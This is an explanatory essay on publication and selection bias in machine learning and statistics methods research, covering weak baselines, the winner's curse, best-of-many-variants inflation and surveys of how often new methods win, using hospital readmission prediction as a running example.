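# Publication bias toward new methods in computational research, and its effect on comparisons between simple and sophisticated models

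## New methods, baselines and the forms that bias can take

Publication bias exists in a field when a study's chance of being published depends on its result as well as on its soundness and interest. Medical researchers have studied it in clinical trials for decades because they worry that trials of useless drugs go unpublished. A similar worry applies to computational fields such as machine learning, statistics and bioinformatics, where researchers develop algorithms to classify tumour samples, forecast electricity demand or recommend films. Researchers who introduce a new algorithm almost always report that it beats the existing ones, and it is hard to see how so many of them could be right.

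Older and simpler methods often lose comparisons with new ones, so publication bias bears on a long dispute about whether complicated models are worth the trouble. Participants tend to merge three claims: that authors oversell new methods, that this overselling hurts simple models in particular, and that simple models are as good as complicated ones. Any of these could be true without the others. Authors can oversell a new simple model as easily as a new neural network, and an oversold network may still be better than earlier methods.

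### How a method paper argues

A method paper is a paper whose main contribution is a new algorithm, model or statistical procedure. In most, the authors describe the method, choose some datasets and a few existing methods as baselines, run every method on each dataset, and report the scores in a table, usually with the best in bold. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three comparisons that a new deep learning method needs. An ablation removes one component at a time to check that each contributes something. A comparison with a simple baseline tests whether a much plainer model does as well. A comparison with the state of the art tests the method against the best existing models of similar complexity. Authors can do one of these thoroughly and skip another, and readers may not notice because the table looks full either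 way.

A benchmark is a fixed set of datasets, measures and rules for comparing methods. Peters, Brenner and colleagues (2018), in *Putting benchmarks in their rightful place*, an editorial in a computational biology journal, also include the scores of tools already run. A third party maintains some benchmarks, but the inventors of a method often assemble their own while still developing it. Peters and colleagues regard most of these as questionable, even when the inventors try to keep benchmarking separate from development.

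Most models also have hyperparameters, which are settings that the fitting procedure does not choose, such as the number of layers in a neural network or how long to train it. Tuning is the search for the hyperparameter values at which a model performs best. It takes time and computing power, and a researcher can tune one model extensively and another not at all. A model's score in a table therefore depends on how somebody set it up, and may be far from the best it can achieve.

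### An example: predicting hospital readmission

American hospitals want to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge, partly because Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, cuts payments to hospitals with high readmission rates. The usual simple model is logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a patient (age, number of earlier stays, a blood value) by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. A neural network computes one or more layers of intermediate sums from the same facts and applies a nonlinear function to each sum. This lets it pick up combinations, such as a drug that matters only in patients with weak kidneys, which logistic regression misses unless someone adds the combination by hand. The standard score is the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen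 patient who was readmitted than to a randomly chosen one who was not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Jamei, Nisnevich and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting all-cause risk of 30-day hospital readmission using artificial neural networks*, used records of more than 300,000 hospital stays in California. Their network reached an AUC of 0.78, while logistic regression, given the same 1,667 facts about each patient, reached 0.66. That is a very large gap for this problem, and judging by the methods section, some of it probably came from unequal tuning. After the network led in an early round of experiments, the researchers concentrated on optimising it and tried a variety of designs, but they ran logistic regression on the default settings of a software package. Logistic regression scored 0.72 when it had only the 100 most relevant facts, so adding the other 1,567 made it worse.

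Iwagami, Inokuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of machine-learning and logistic regression models*, suspect that the California regression overfitted because it had no penalty on large weights. The package's defaults do include a penalty, though a weak one for so large a dataset. Their own study covered 38 Japanese hospitals, and they tuned every model. With 1,543 variables per patient, logistic regression with a penalty scored 0.755, a deep neural network 0.720, and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, 0.764. The two studies do not contradict each other, because the patients and records differed and, Iwagami and colleagues think, their mostly yes-or-no data gave a network little to work with. But the California table alone does not show how much of the network's lead came from the network and how much from neglect of the regression.

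The example also shows that "simple" and "sophisticated" are relative terms. A simple model has few fitted parts or design choices for its field, and a sophisticated one has many. Logistic regression on 1,667 facts is simple compared with a neural network but sophisticated compared with LACE, a hospital scoring rule that uses four. Boosted trees are the sophisticated option in the Japanese study, but researchers who compare them with large neural networks often treat them as the simple one. Ellington and colleagues had a language model write what they call simple baselines. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used boosted trees and 47 used a neural network library. These baselines were simple mainly because each had to run within 30 minutes on an ordinary processor, without pretrained parts.

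### Where bias enters a study

Some distortions arise while researchers design and run the comparison. A weak baseline is a competitor that is easy to beat because it is outdated, poorly tuned or run under worse conditions than it could have been. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, describe this as underestimating the baseline's performance. This can happen without bad faith. According to Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, researchers tend to accept a poor score when a programming error affects a competitor, but when the error affects their own algorithm, they look for it until they find it.

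Unequal data can weaken a baseline as much as unequal tuning. In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, a Google study, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) gave neural networks each patient's entire record and obtained readmission AUCs of 0.77 and 0.76 at two hospitals. The baseline in their main table, a logistic model with a handful of variables from a published score, reached 0.70 and 0.68. The comparison fairly tests whether the new system beats the kind of score clinicians already use, but it cannot separate the effect of the neural networks from the effect of having far more data about each patient.

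Overfitting a method to its test data happens during development. Researchers normally fit a model on one part of the data and score it on another part, the test set, because a flexible model can memorise the cases it has seen. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based prediction model for 30-day readmission risk in elderly patients*, give a stark case: their neural network had an AUC of 0.990 on the 609 patients used for fitting and 0.683 on 261 others, while logistic regression went from 0.711 to 0.708. The held-out patients exposed the memorising. They protect against it only as long as the researchers do not also use them to make decisions, however, and Wang and colleagues compared eight models on those 261 patients, chose one that combined several others and had the highest score, 0.867, and reported that same score as its performance. The best of eight noisy scores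 is likely to be partly luck. (The figures call for caution anyway. Of the patients this model flagged, 82% supposedly came back, which is arithmetically possible only if about half the patients tested were readmitted, and the true share was one in eight.)

The same thing can happen gradually. An inventor adjusts a new method and checks its score, and after fifty rounds the method suits those particular datasets. Boulesteix and colleagues consider this probably the subtlest source of exaggeration, since trial and error is also how good methods come about. A whole field can do the same by reusing one test set, a problem that *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) treats separately from publication bias. Rajkomar and colleagues guarded against it by keeping their test set hidden until the final evaluation.

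Outcome reporting bias arises at the writing stage, when researchers have their results and decide which to show. They may report only the datasets on which the method won or the measure on which it looks best, and they choose which comparison goes into the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for researchers' choices about data, measures, settings, competitors and emphasis. They accept the freedom itself, but see a problem when researchers make or change these choices after they know the results, because each choice then tends to be slightly biased toward a favourable result, and these small biases add up.

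Publication bias in the strict sense comes last, when a whole study is either published or not. A reviewer or editor may reject it because the new method lost, or the authors may expect rejection and never write it up. Publication bias affects which studies are published, whereas outcome reporting bias affects which results are reported within a study. A careful paper with well-tuned baselines can still mislead if it is the one lucky success among many attempts, and a weak baseline would mislead even if journals published everything. The biases also reinforce one another, since authors who know that journals favor papers in which the new method wins have a reason to tune the baseline less carefully.

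### Ten teams with the same idea

Boulesteix and colleagues illustrate the combined effect with an imaginary case. Ten teams working on the same question have the same promising idea, but it does not work. Eight teams get disappointing results and move on to something else. The ninth gets a false positive, with the new method coming out ahead by chance. The tenth adjusts the method's details until it wins on the data at hand. Only the last two teams publish, and both papers favour the new method.

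A reader who searches the literature finds two independent teams in agreement, which looks like a successful replication. An eleventh team may take up the idea as a result. Yet no team has done anything that most researchers would call misconduct, and the ninth team did nothing wrong.

One could defend the eight teams for not publishing, because a failed attempt does not prove that an idea is bad, and the successful teams may have found a trick that the others missed. Boulesteix and colleagues accept that publishing every failure would be impossible and uninteresting, and that most researchers, themselves included, probably have more ideas that disappoint than ideas that work. They would rather see negative findings published inside large comparison studies. They call the story a caricature but expect milder versions to be common. They cannot easily produce a real example, because the evidence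 would be unpublished work.

### What makes a comparison neutral

Their remedy is the neutral comparison study, for which they set three criteria.

A. The comparison itself is the main point of the article, and the authors are not introducing a new method in it.

B. The authors are reasonably neutral. Someone who has used several of the methods in statistical consulting is more neutral than someone who published one of them six months earlier.

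The authors choose measures, methods and datasets rationally, for instance by including only methods used in at least three applied studies, or by sampling datasets from a collection that represents the domain.

A later paper, *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, tightens the second criterion by requiring that neutral researchers have no preferred method and, at least as a group, have about equal experience with each one. Statisticians who have spent their careers on regression may fail this test even if they have never invented a method.

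Boulesteix and colleagues compare research on methods to clinical trials, in which a drug goes through small early trials (phases I and II), a large comparative trial (phase III), and monitoring after approval (phase IV). They liken a method paper to the early trials and a well-planned neutral comparison to phases III and IV. They suggest that medical journals printing only underpowered early trials would be hard to imagine, yet data analysis journals come close to this. They acknowledge that the analogy has limits, since an algorithm is cheaper to develop than a drug and its failure seldom has direct consequences for anyone's life. They still consider the table in a method paper useful for illustrating that the method is promising, but think other teams should then evaluate it.

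### The puzzle

In papers that propose a new method, that method almost always wins. Boulesteix and colleagues found no negative result in any of the 43 method papers they surveyed. More recently, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed work on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class so that a model can learn it better. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported it as the best overall, although 41 of those mentioned an exception. These results can't be combined into a ranking, because a method that comes first in one study ranks below the new method in later studies that include it. New methods need not be sophisticated, but in fields where deep learning is popular they usually are, so the literature there gives the impression that complex models steadily improve on simple ones.

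Independent comparisons are often less favorable to new methods, and Ellington and colleagues collect examples from several fields. None of seven deep learning models for predicting how cells respond to genetic changes, five of them large pretrained models, beat simple baselines. On nine datasets, one-layer linear models forecast long time series better than the Transformer networks tested against them. On 45 medium-sized tabular datasets, models built from decision trees outperformed neural networks even after extensive tuning. In recommendation, simpler heuristics could often beat six of the seven neural methods whose results other researchers could reproduce. Ellington and colleagues then tested 36 published deep learning models from leading journals against baselines written automatically by a language model, and the baselines matched or beat 12 of them. For most tasks, the language model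 could read the published score before it started, which gave it a target.

Readmission research has the same split. In *Neural networks versus Logistic regression for 30 days all-cause readmission prediction*, Allam, Nagy and colleagues (2018) got an AUC of 0.642 from their best neural network and 0.643 from penalized logistic regression in heart failure patients. In *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions*, Ghosh, Khezrimotlagh and colleagues (2026) call the evidence "paradoxical" because many studies report that machine learning performs better, while systematic reviews find modest and inconsistent gains.

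Independent comparisons do not always favour simpler models either. Boosted trees beat logistic regression in all six versions of the Japanese data, and 24 of the 36 deep learning models still outperformed the quick baselines. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) describes independent benchmark results for new variable selection methods only as more mixed than the inventors' own.

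New methods' repeated wins may have more than one explanation. Chance combined with selective publication could produce them even if nobody biased a comparison, as happened with the ninth team. Inventors may also pick weak baselines, tune their own method more than its competitors, fit it to the test data or report only the favorable results. Finally, the progress may be real but exaggerated, and *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* found signs of this in its field.

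Other explanations concern the independent comparisons. Inventors know how to run their own method, and outsiders may run it badly, which would penalise models that need expert handling. Some outsiders have long experience with simple models and little with complicated ones. A finding that linear regression beats a celebrated neural network is also surprising, and editors tend to favour surprising results. Finally, the datasets may differ in ways that matter, such as their size, the kinds of variables they contain and how much nonlinear pattern there is to find. In that case, a benchmark that favours simple models and one that favours sophisticated models could both be correct.

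## How selection alone can make a new method look better

We can calculate how large a lead a new method can gain from chance and selective publication alone. The calculation also shows what evidence would distinguish luck from a neglected baseline, and both from real improvement.

### A formal definition

Statisticians who study research on methods have turned publication bias into a formula. They describe each study by five yes-or-no variables. P equals 1 if the study appears in print. S equals 1 if it looks successful, in the sense that its results suggest the new method is better. B equals 1 if the new method truly is better, which nobody can observe directly. M equals 1 if the idea made sense before anyone ran the study, and D equals 1 if the design is sound, with suitable datasets and measures and working code. Publication bias exists when

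Pr(P = 1 | S = 1, M, D) > Pr(P = 1 | S = 0, M, D).

The vertical bar means "given". Among studies that are equally sensible and equally sound, the successful ones have a better chance of appearing.

A more obvious definition, the odds ratio of publication for successful versus unsuccessful studies, leaves out M and D and can mislead in both directions. Suppose 60 of 100 studies of sensible ideas succeed, and 10 of 100 studies of hopeless ideas do. If journals publish half of the sensible studies whatever the result and none of the hopeless ones, they publish 30 of 70 successes and 20 of 130 failures. The odds ratio is about 4, even though the journals did not consider success when choosing what to publish.

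The ratio can also hide a bias. Suppose 30 of 100 sound studies succeed, and journals publish 80% of the successes and 40% of the failures. Suppose also that 80 of 100 unsound studies succeed, but journals publish only 20% of the successes and 10% of the failures because reviewers are wary of these studies. Success doubles a study's chance of publication in both groups. Yet journals publish 36% of all successes and 33% of all failures, which looks almost fair.

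The second example assumes that unsound studies succeed more often, which is reasonable to expect because a researcher who omits the strongest competitor, or shows only the favourable datasets, is more likely to report a win. An editor who treats success as the sign of a good method therefore also selects for bad designs. If the journals in the example stopped checking designs and printed every success, 80 of their 110 papers (73%) would be unsound, compared with half of the submissions.

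Editors could judge M and D instead and ignore S. Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) propose a version of this in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*. Reviewers would assess the hypothesis and the planned experiments, the researchers would run the experiments only after acceptance, and the paper would appear whatever they found. Gencoglu and colleagues doubt that this would work for every paper, mostly because good reviewers are scarce. Judging soundness is also hard. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* notes that researchers always have some rationale for leaving out a particular baseline. It recommends comparing every new variable selection method with a model that uses all the variables and with KBest, one of the simplest selection methods.

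Bias in this sense is not always bad. If a senseless idea fails, a report of the failure is of little use, but if it unexpectedly works, people should hear about it. A journal that publishes only the surprising success is biased according to the formula, but it is probably behaving sensibly.

### How large a published lead becomes

The definition concerns whether studies appear, and leaves open how much their numbers mislead. For that, a simple model is enough. Let δ be the true lead of a new method over a baseline, and let the lead that a researcher observes be

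d = δ + noise,

where the noise is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. It comes from the particular test cases and datasets, and for neural networks also from the random numbers that start the training. Gencoglu and colleagues cite work in which a change of random seed alone produced statistically significant differences between leading models.

If the new method is only as good as the baseline (δ = 0) and only studies with d > 0 are published, half of the studies appear, and their average lead is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. Each of these studies may still have been fair. For any δ, the average published lead is δ + σφ(δ/σ)/Φ(δ/σ), where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. A study of a method that is truly worse by σ is still published 16% of the time, with an average lead of 0.53σ. If the method is truly better by σ, the study is published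 84% of the time, with an average lead of 1.29σ. If it is better by 2σ, the average published lead is 2.06σ, which is hardly an exaggeration.

A stricter filter does not solve this problem. If journals require a lead that is statistically significant at the 5% level (one-sided), only one in twenty methods with no real advantage gets through, but the average lead of those that do is 2.06σ, about the same as a method that really is 2σ better would average without the filter.

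Economists call this the winner's curse. *Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science* describes it in auctions for oil drilling rights, where each company bids according to its own estimate of the reserves. The estimates may be right on average, but the company with the highest one bids the most, so the winner has usually overestimated, sometimes by enough to lose money. Experienced bidders know this and lower their bids. Readers of method papers could similarly discount published leads, but they would need some idea of σ, and many tables give no indication of it.

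The exaggeration is larger when the options are closer in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated its size in a correction to their earlier paper on decision analysis, using three options whose true values are spaced Δ apart and whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the option with the highest estimate overstates its value on average by 0.85 when the options are equal, by 0.54 when Δ is 1 and by 0.07 when Δ is 3. (The earlier paper gave 0.22 for Δ = 1 because of a simulation error.) In the simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026), the exaggeration is also largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties. Much methods research meets these conditions, because researchers compare similar models on a handful of datasets and the leads are small.

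### Ten variants of one idea

So far we have assumed that each team runs its comparison once, but most teams try several versions of their method and report the best. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options of equal true value. On average, the estimate for the best of two overstates its true value by 0.56σ, the best of three by 0.85σ and the best of ten by 1.54σ. The calculation uses the fact that the best of n scores falls below a given value only if all n do. If the scores are independent and each falls below that value with probability F, the best does with probability Fⁿ. A useless variant scores at or below the baseline half the time, so ten independent ones all do with probability (1/2)¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and the researcher finds a "win" 99.9% of the time.

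The winner's curse does not require normally distributed scores. If each variant's score is right on average, then the highest score is, on average, at least as high as the true performance of the best variant, because it is never below that variant's score. The variant that earned the highest score is at most as good as the best one, so on average its score does not understate its true performance. With any real noise, the score will usually be too high.

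Real variants are not independent. Ten versions of a neural network share most of their design, and they all face the same test cases and the same baseline. If every pair of leads has correlation ρ, each lead can be split into a part common to all and a part of its own,

dᵢ = σ(√ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·Eᵢ),

a device that *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses for normal variables of this kind. Z raises or lowers all ten leads together and averages zero, so picking the best exploits only the Eᵢ, and the expected lead shrinks to 1.54σ√(1−ρ).

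| Correlation between the ten leads | Average lead of the best variant | How often it beats the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54σ | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.09σ | 91% |
| 0.9 | 0.49σ | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |

The row for 0.5 is probably a better starting point than the first row. If the baseline happens to score low, all ten leads rise together. When the variants' scores and the baseline's are independent and equally noisy, this shared effect alone makes the correlation between any two leads exactly 0.5. The ten variants and the baseline are then equally likely to score highest, so the baseline comes first one time in eleven.

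Published models can get largely the same examples right and wrong. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a benchmark for labelling photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6. They think this similarity helps explain why years of reuse have done so little damage to the ImageNet test set.

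When variants also differ in real quality, picking the best brings a real gain as well as a lucky one. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, expresses the lucky part in terms of reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality. If true differences between ten variants are as large as the noise, reliability is one half. The winner then appears about 2.18σ better than the average variant, of which 1.09σ is real and 1.09σ is luck. Trying many variants is therefore legitimate, but reporting the same score that was used to pick the winner is a problem.

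Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many models there privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so the difference is unremarkable, but a company that could drop the lower score would have moved up four places with the same model.

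In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used search programs to try different instructions for eleven language models on maths and law questions, then scored all the instructions the programs had kept on a separate set of questions. Reporting the highest score on those questions overstated the tuned systems' performance by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points on average, depending on the subject and the search program. One model got 19.6% of the maths questions right with its default instructions. After tuning, its best instruction scored 21.4%, but the reference estimate for the tuned system was 19.3%, slightly worse than no tuning. Luck accounts for only part of the overstatement, because the reference estimate spreads its weight over several good instructions instead of picking one.

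The usual solution is to choose the winner using one set of data and score it using another. In *Valuing Winners*, methods that do this have a bias close to zero but have less data for each step.

### A baseline that nobody tuned

Fresh data does nothing about a weak baseline. Suppose the researchers left the baseline on default settings, which cost it b points on every dataset. The observed lead is now

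d = δ + b + noise.

Suppose δ is 0, b is 1 point and the noise on a single dataset is 2 points. With one dataset, the new method wins 69% of the time, and its average published lead is 2.0 points, half of it due to selection. With 25 datasets, the noise in the average falls to 0.4 points, so selection adds almost nothing and the average published lead is 1.0 points. But the new method now wins 99.4% of the time despite having no real advantage, because averaging over more datasets reduces the noise and leaves b unchanged.

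Arbuzov describes the same effect in panels of judges. Averaging reduces the judges' random errors but not the bias they share. If the biases of twelve judges correlate at 0.9, averaging reduces bias only about as much as it would with 1.1 independent judges. Random error falls to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel is much more consistent but hardly less biased.

Real shifts vary from one dataset to another, and this variation averages out over many datasets, but the mean shift remains. These shifts can be large. In the Californian readmission study, giving logistic regression only the 100 most relevant facts would have halved the neural network's lead, even without any tuning. Adding datasets reduces the effect of luck only if the researchers choose them beforehand. A researcher who runs 25 datasets and reports only the best ten has made another selection.

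### How many successes are real

The probability that the new method in a successful paper is truly better, Pr(B = 1 | S = 1), depends partly on how often new ideas are truly better. Suppose 20 of 100 ideas are truly better and studies detect 80% of those, which gives 16 real successes. If 5% of the other 80 ideas also come out ahead, there are 4 false successes, and 16 of 20 successes, or 80%, are real. If 40% come out ahead, there are 32 false successes, and only 16 of 48, or a third, are real.

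Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, puts this in a formula. If R is the ratio of true to untrue ideas in a field, β the chance of missing a true one and α the false positive rate, the share of positive findings that are true is

(1 − β)R / (R − βR + α).

With R = 0.25, β = 0.2 and α = 0.05 this gives the same 80%.

Ten careful teams can together reach a false positive rate of 40%. If each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one gets one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The teams also detect almost every good idea, so 20 of the 52 ideas with at least one success are good, or 38%. One team that tries ten independent variants and tests each at the 5% level gets the same figures. Ioannidis also models bias directly, as the share u of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as positive. This bias raises the number of real successes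 as well as false ones, and 35% of successes are real when u is set to give a 40% false positive rate.

These results depend heavily on the assumed 20%, and nobody knows the true figure for any field. If half of all new ideas were truly better, two thirds of the successes would be real even with a false positive rate of 40%. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* reports that critics of Ioannidis have called his assumptions pessimistic. His framework also treats every claim as either true or false, which fits methods research badly because two different algorithms are hardly ever exactly equal.

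Suppose the true leads of new methods vary continuously around zero with standard deviation τ, and the noise in a comparison has standard deviation σ. The best guess at a method's true lead is its observed lead multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²), which is Arbuzov's reliability again. If true leads vary about as much as the noise, the best guess is half the published lead. If they vary half as much as the noise, it is a fifth. This assumes one honest comparison per paper. The discount should be larger if a paper reports the best of ten variants.

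Ioannidis also considers a field with no real effects to find, where the average reported effect measures only the researchers' bias. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied a similar case in research on decision rules. Researchers often fit a model to past data, choose the rule that does best according to the model, and also use a model to estimate the rule's benefit. When Bastani and colleagues applied such methods where the true benefit was zero, the estimated gains were around 60%. Published gains range from 22% to 75%, and 53 of the 55 papers they sampled from one journal relied on this kind of evaluation. Some of the published gains may be real, but their size is not evidence that they are.

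### Whether simple models suffer in particular

In this model, the advantage goes to whichever method the paper proposes, simple or complex, so a researcher who proposes a linear model and compares it with a neural network gains the same 0.80σ from selection alone. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite a study of survival prediction in which even a simple baseline could take almost any rank, depending on the choice of datasets, measures and ways of averaging.

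The bias works against simple models when the proposed method is usually the more sophisticated one. Suppose that simple and sophisticated models are equally good, and that every paper compares one of each and is published only if the proposed method wins. The proposed method then leads by an average of 0.80σ in published papers. If 90% of those papers propose the sophisticated model, its average lead in the literature is 0.9 × 0.80σ − 0.1 × 0.80σ, or 0.64σ. If half of them do, its average lead is zero, even though each paper exaggerates as much as before.

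Sophisticated models may also offer more variants to choose from. Gencoglu and colleagues describe "grad student descent", in which students start from an existing network and change it by trial and error until the result is publishable. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of choices, and the same design gives a different score with each random seed. Ordinary linear regression gives the same answer every time and has little to adjust apart from the choice of variables. Suppose researchers who propose networks report the best of ten independent variants and those who propose simple models report the best of two. Averaged over equal numbers of both kinds of paper, the literature would favour networks by (1.54σ − 0.56σ)/2, or 0.49σ. The advantage disappears if researchers also report the best of an equal number of baseline variants, because the expected difference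 is then zero.

It is harder to say which kind of model tuning favours. A researcher who spends months on a network and runs the regression on default settings favours the network, as happened in California. But bad settings usually hurt a network more than a regression, so neglect should weaken a sophisticated baseline more than a simple one. Equal effort doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recommend that researchers report the expected best score for every number of settings tried, instead of a single maximum. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) summarises one of their findings as being that a researcher with a small tuning budget may conclude that a smaller model beats a bigger one, and with a large budget the opposite. Giving every model only five attempts therefore tends to favour the simple ones.

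Papers that debunk sophisticated models are also subject to selection. Ioannidis points out that negative results may become attractive once another team has claimed a positive one, so extreme claims and extreme refutations can alternate quickly. When a paper shows that linear regression beats a famous network, the regression is in effect the new method, and its lead should be treated with the same caution.

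Selection therefore puts simple models at a disadvantage in fields where most papers propose a complicated method and use an untuned simple model as the baseline, as deep learning papers often do. This bias depends on which methods papers propose, so it could change. Simple models may still be worse after correcting for it. If a network's published lead is 5σ and selection among ten variants accounts for 1.5σ of it, the network still has a large lead of 3.5σ.

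### What each explanation predicts

The near-perfect win rates of new methods in their own papers do not distinguish methods that are better from methods that only benefited from selection. A method that is truly 2σ better wins 98% of fair comparisons without selection, and a method with no real advantage wins 99.9% if the best of ten independent variants is reported. Repeating the comparison under changed conditions separates the two explanations.

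| If the lead comes from | New data, same settings | Same data, well-tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Luck and selective publication | Vanishes | Mostly stays |
| The best of many variants | Loses the lucky part | Mostly stays |
| Hand-picked datasets | Shrinks or vanishes | Mostly stays |
| An untuned baseline | Stays | Shrinks or vanishes |
| Genuine progress | Stays | Stays |

The pure cases are rare, and a lead that shrinks by half in both columns is what one would expect from a mix of all these causes. The size of the leads also helps tell the causes apart. Leads due to luck should cluster just above zero and shrink as studies use more datasets. Leads from an untuned baseline or from real progress should stay about the same size.

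Gains on ImageNet appear to reflect real progress. Other researchers, whose work Mania and colleagues summarise, built a new test set by following the original procedure and ran the existing models on it. Scores generally fell, but the models that had done better on the old test set also did better on the new one. This included the newer models, whose designers had had more time to adapt to the old images. The comparison was mainly between neural networks, and it tests the first column of the table more than the second.

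An independent comparison can also fail to reproduce a new method's lead because the outsiders ran the method badly. If so, the lead should return when the inventors, or others experienced with the method, set it up on the same new data. If it does not return, the outsiders' lack of skill is unlikely to explain the failure.

If publication bias works against simple models in particular, simple methods should do worse as baselines than in neutral comparisons, and the drop should be smaller for sophisticated methods. If the bias merely favours new methods, simple methods should win in the papers that propose them about as often as sophisticated ones do, and their lead should shrink about as much afterwards.

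## How often published papers report that the new method wins

Several research groups have counted how often the new method wins in published papers. Their results depend heavily on how they define a win.

### What counts as a win

The 43 method papers without a negative result, mentioned earlier, come from a survey of seven journals in bioinformatics, computational statistics and machine learning. Boulesteix and colleagues searched the 5,100 articles these journals published from 2010 to 2012 for those on supervised classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes. They went through the titles by hand because a pilot study had shown that keywords missed many relevant articles. This left 59 articles, of which 55 compared at least two methods on real data. Among these 55 articles, 43 proposed a new method and 12 only compared existing ones.

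They took each outcome from the authors' own conclusions, without checking the figures, and defined three kinds of "winner":

- The authors claim that the new method is more accurate than the others in general.
- The authors claim similar accuracy plus some other advantage, such as faster computation or better results in special cases. A new simple model that matched a neural network and ran much faster would belong here.
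- The authors say only that the new method performs about as well as its competitors, and may mention a drawback.

The 43 papers were split roughly equally among these descriptions, with slightly more claiming general superiority. About a third reported something close to a draw. Boulesteix and colleagues found no paper that proposed a method and concluded that it was worse than existing ones. They admit that the categories are vague and the sorting subjective, but the unclear boundary between a win and a draw does not change the finding that no paper reported a loss.

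If the 43 papers were a random sample and more than about 7% of all such papers were negative, the probability of finding no negative paper would be below 5%. Boulesteix and colleagues deliberately avoided such calculations because their sample was small and papers from the same journal or team may not be independent.

Five of the 12 pure comparisons named no clear winner. This suggests that people without a new method to promote are more willing to report an unclear result, but 12 papers are very few, and the two figures measure different things. A comparison paper that names a winner also reports that the other methods lost, so the remaining seven papers don't show how often new methods win. The size of the experiments is unlikely to explain the contrast, because it differed little between the two kinds of paper. The median across all 55 papers was five datasets, six methods and two measures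 of accuracy. *The current landscape and emerging challenges of benchmarking single-cell methods*, a larger survey of software for analysing individual cells, found similar numbers, with a median of five experimental datasets in its 152 method papers and six in its 130 pure comparisons.

Even deciding which method is the new one can be hard. Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026), in *METALEAD*, labelled every result in a different set of 43 machine learning papers as belonging to a baseline, a proposed method or a variation of one. One paper described a method as a baseline in the text but labelled it "Ours" in the table. Another proposed four versions of a method without making clear whether one was the main method. Counting a win by any version as a win for the new method means judging it by the best of the four.

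### More measures, datasets and baselines

Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self‐assessment trap*, surveyed 57 computational biology papers whose authors had assessed their own methods. They found no paper whose authors presented a method as good but not the best. Most papers that reported the best performance used only one or two measures, and when authors used more than two, most methods were not the best on every measure. Norel and colleagues take this as evidence that authors report the niche in which their method does well, sometimes unintentionally. They partly blame referees and journals, which require authors to compare their own algorithm with others and so make them "judge, jury and executioner".

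Some of this pattern would appear without any selective reporting, since leading on five measures is harder than leading on one. Suppose a method leads on 90% of all possible measures and authors pick measures at random. If the measures are independent, the method leads on two out of two 81% of the time, but on five out of five only 59% of the time. Real measures overlap, so the decline would be slower. A better test of selective reporting would be whether methods win a smaller share of measures when authors report more of them.

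When a paper introduces a new method, its ranking of the existing methods may be more trustworthy than the new method's own rank. In *The self-assessment trap* (2011), a post on the blog Simply Statistics, a statistician recalls a conference session on programs that match short DNA fragments to a genome. Every speaker's table had the speaker's own program in first place and an existing program, Bowtie, in second. The statistician concluded that Bowtie was best, since the speakers had a stake in their own programs but apparently none in the order of the rest. Boulesteix and colleagues considered getting neutral comparisons from method papers in this way, by ignoring the new method. They warn that authors probably give competitors less attention than a real comparison study would, which may understate the competitors' performance. Since neglect tends to hurt sophisticated methods more, a ranking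 that leaves out the new method would probably favour simple models.

The number of datasets and baselines also matters. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan examined 28 papers from 1994 to 2025 on filter methods, which choose variables by a score before anyone fits a model. They define the win rate as the share of datasets on which the new method beats every baseline. The mean was 78% over the 25 papers that have a win rate, and ten of these papers reported a win on every dataset. Those ten included seven of the ten papers with at most four datasets, but only two of the 14 known to have used more.

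Ebiele and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in the mean win rate over the decades: researchers began to use more datasets and baselines, and early methods may have been easier to beat. More baselines also make a win harder by definition, because a new method has to beat all of them at once. If a paper compares one new method with seven baselines, all equally good, the new method comes first on one dataset in eight on average. The last column of this table shows this expected win rate, calculated for each paper and then averaged.

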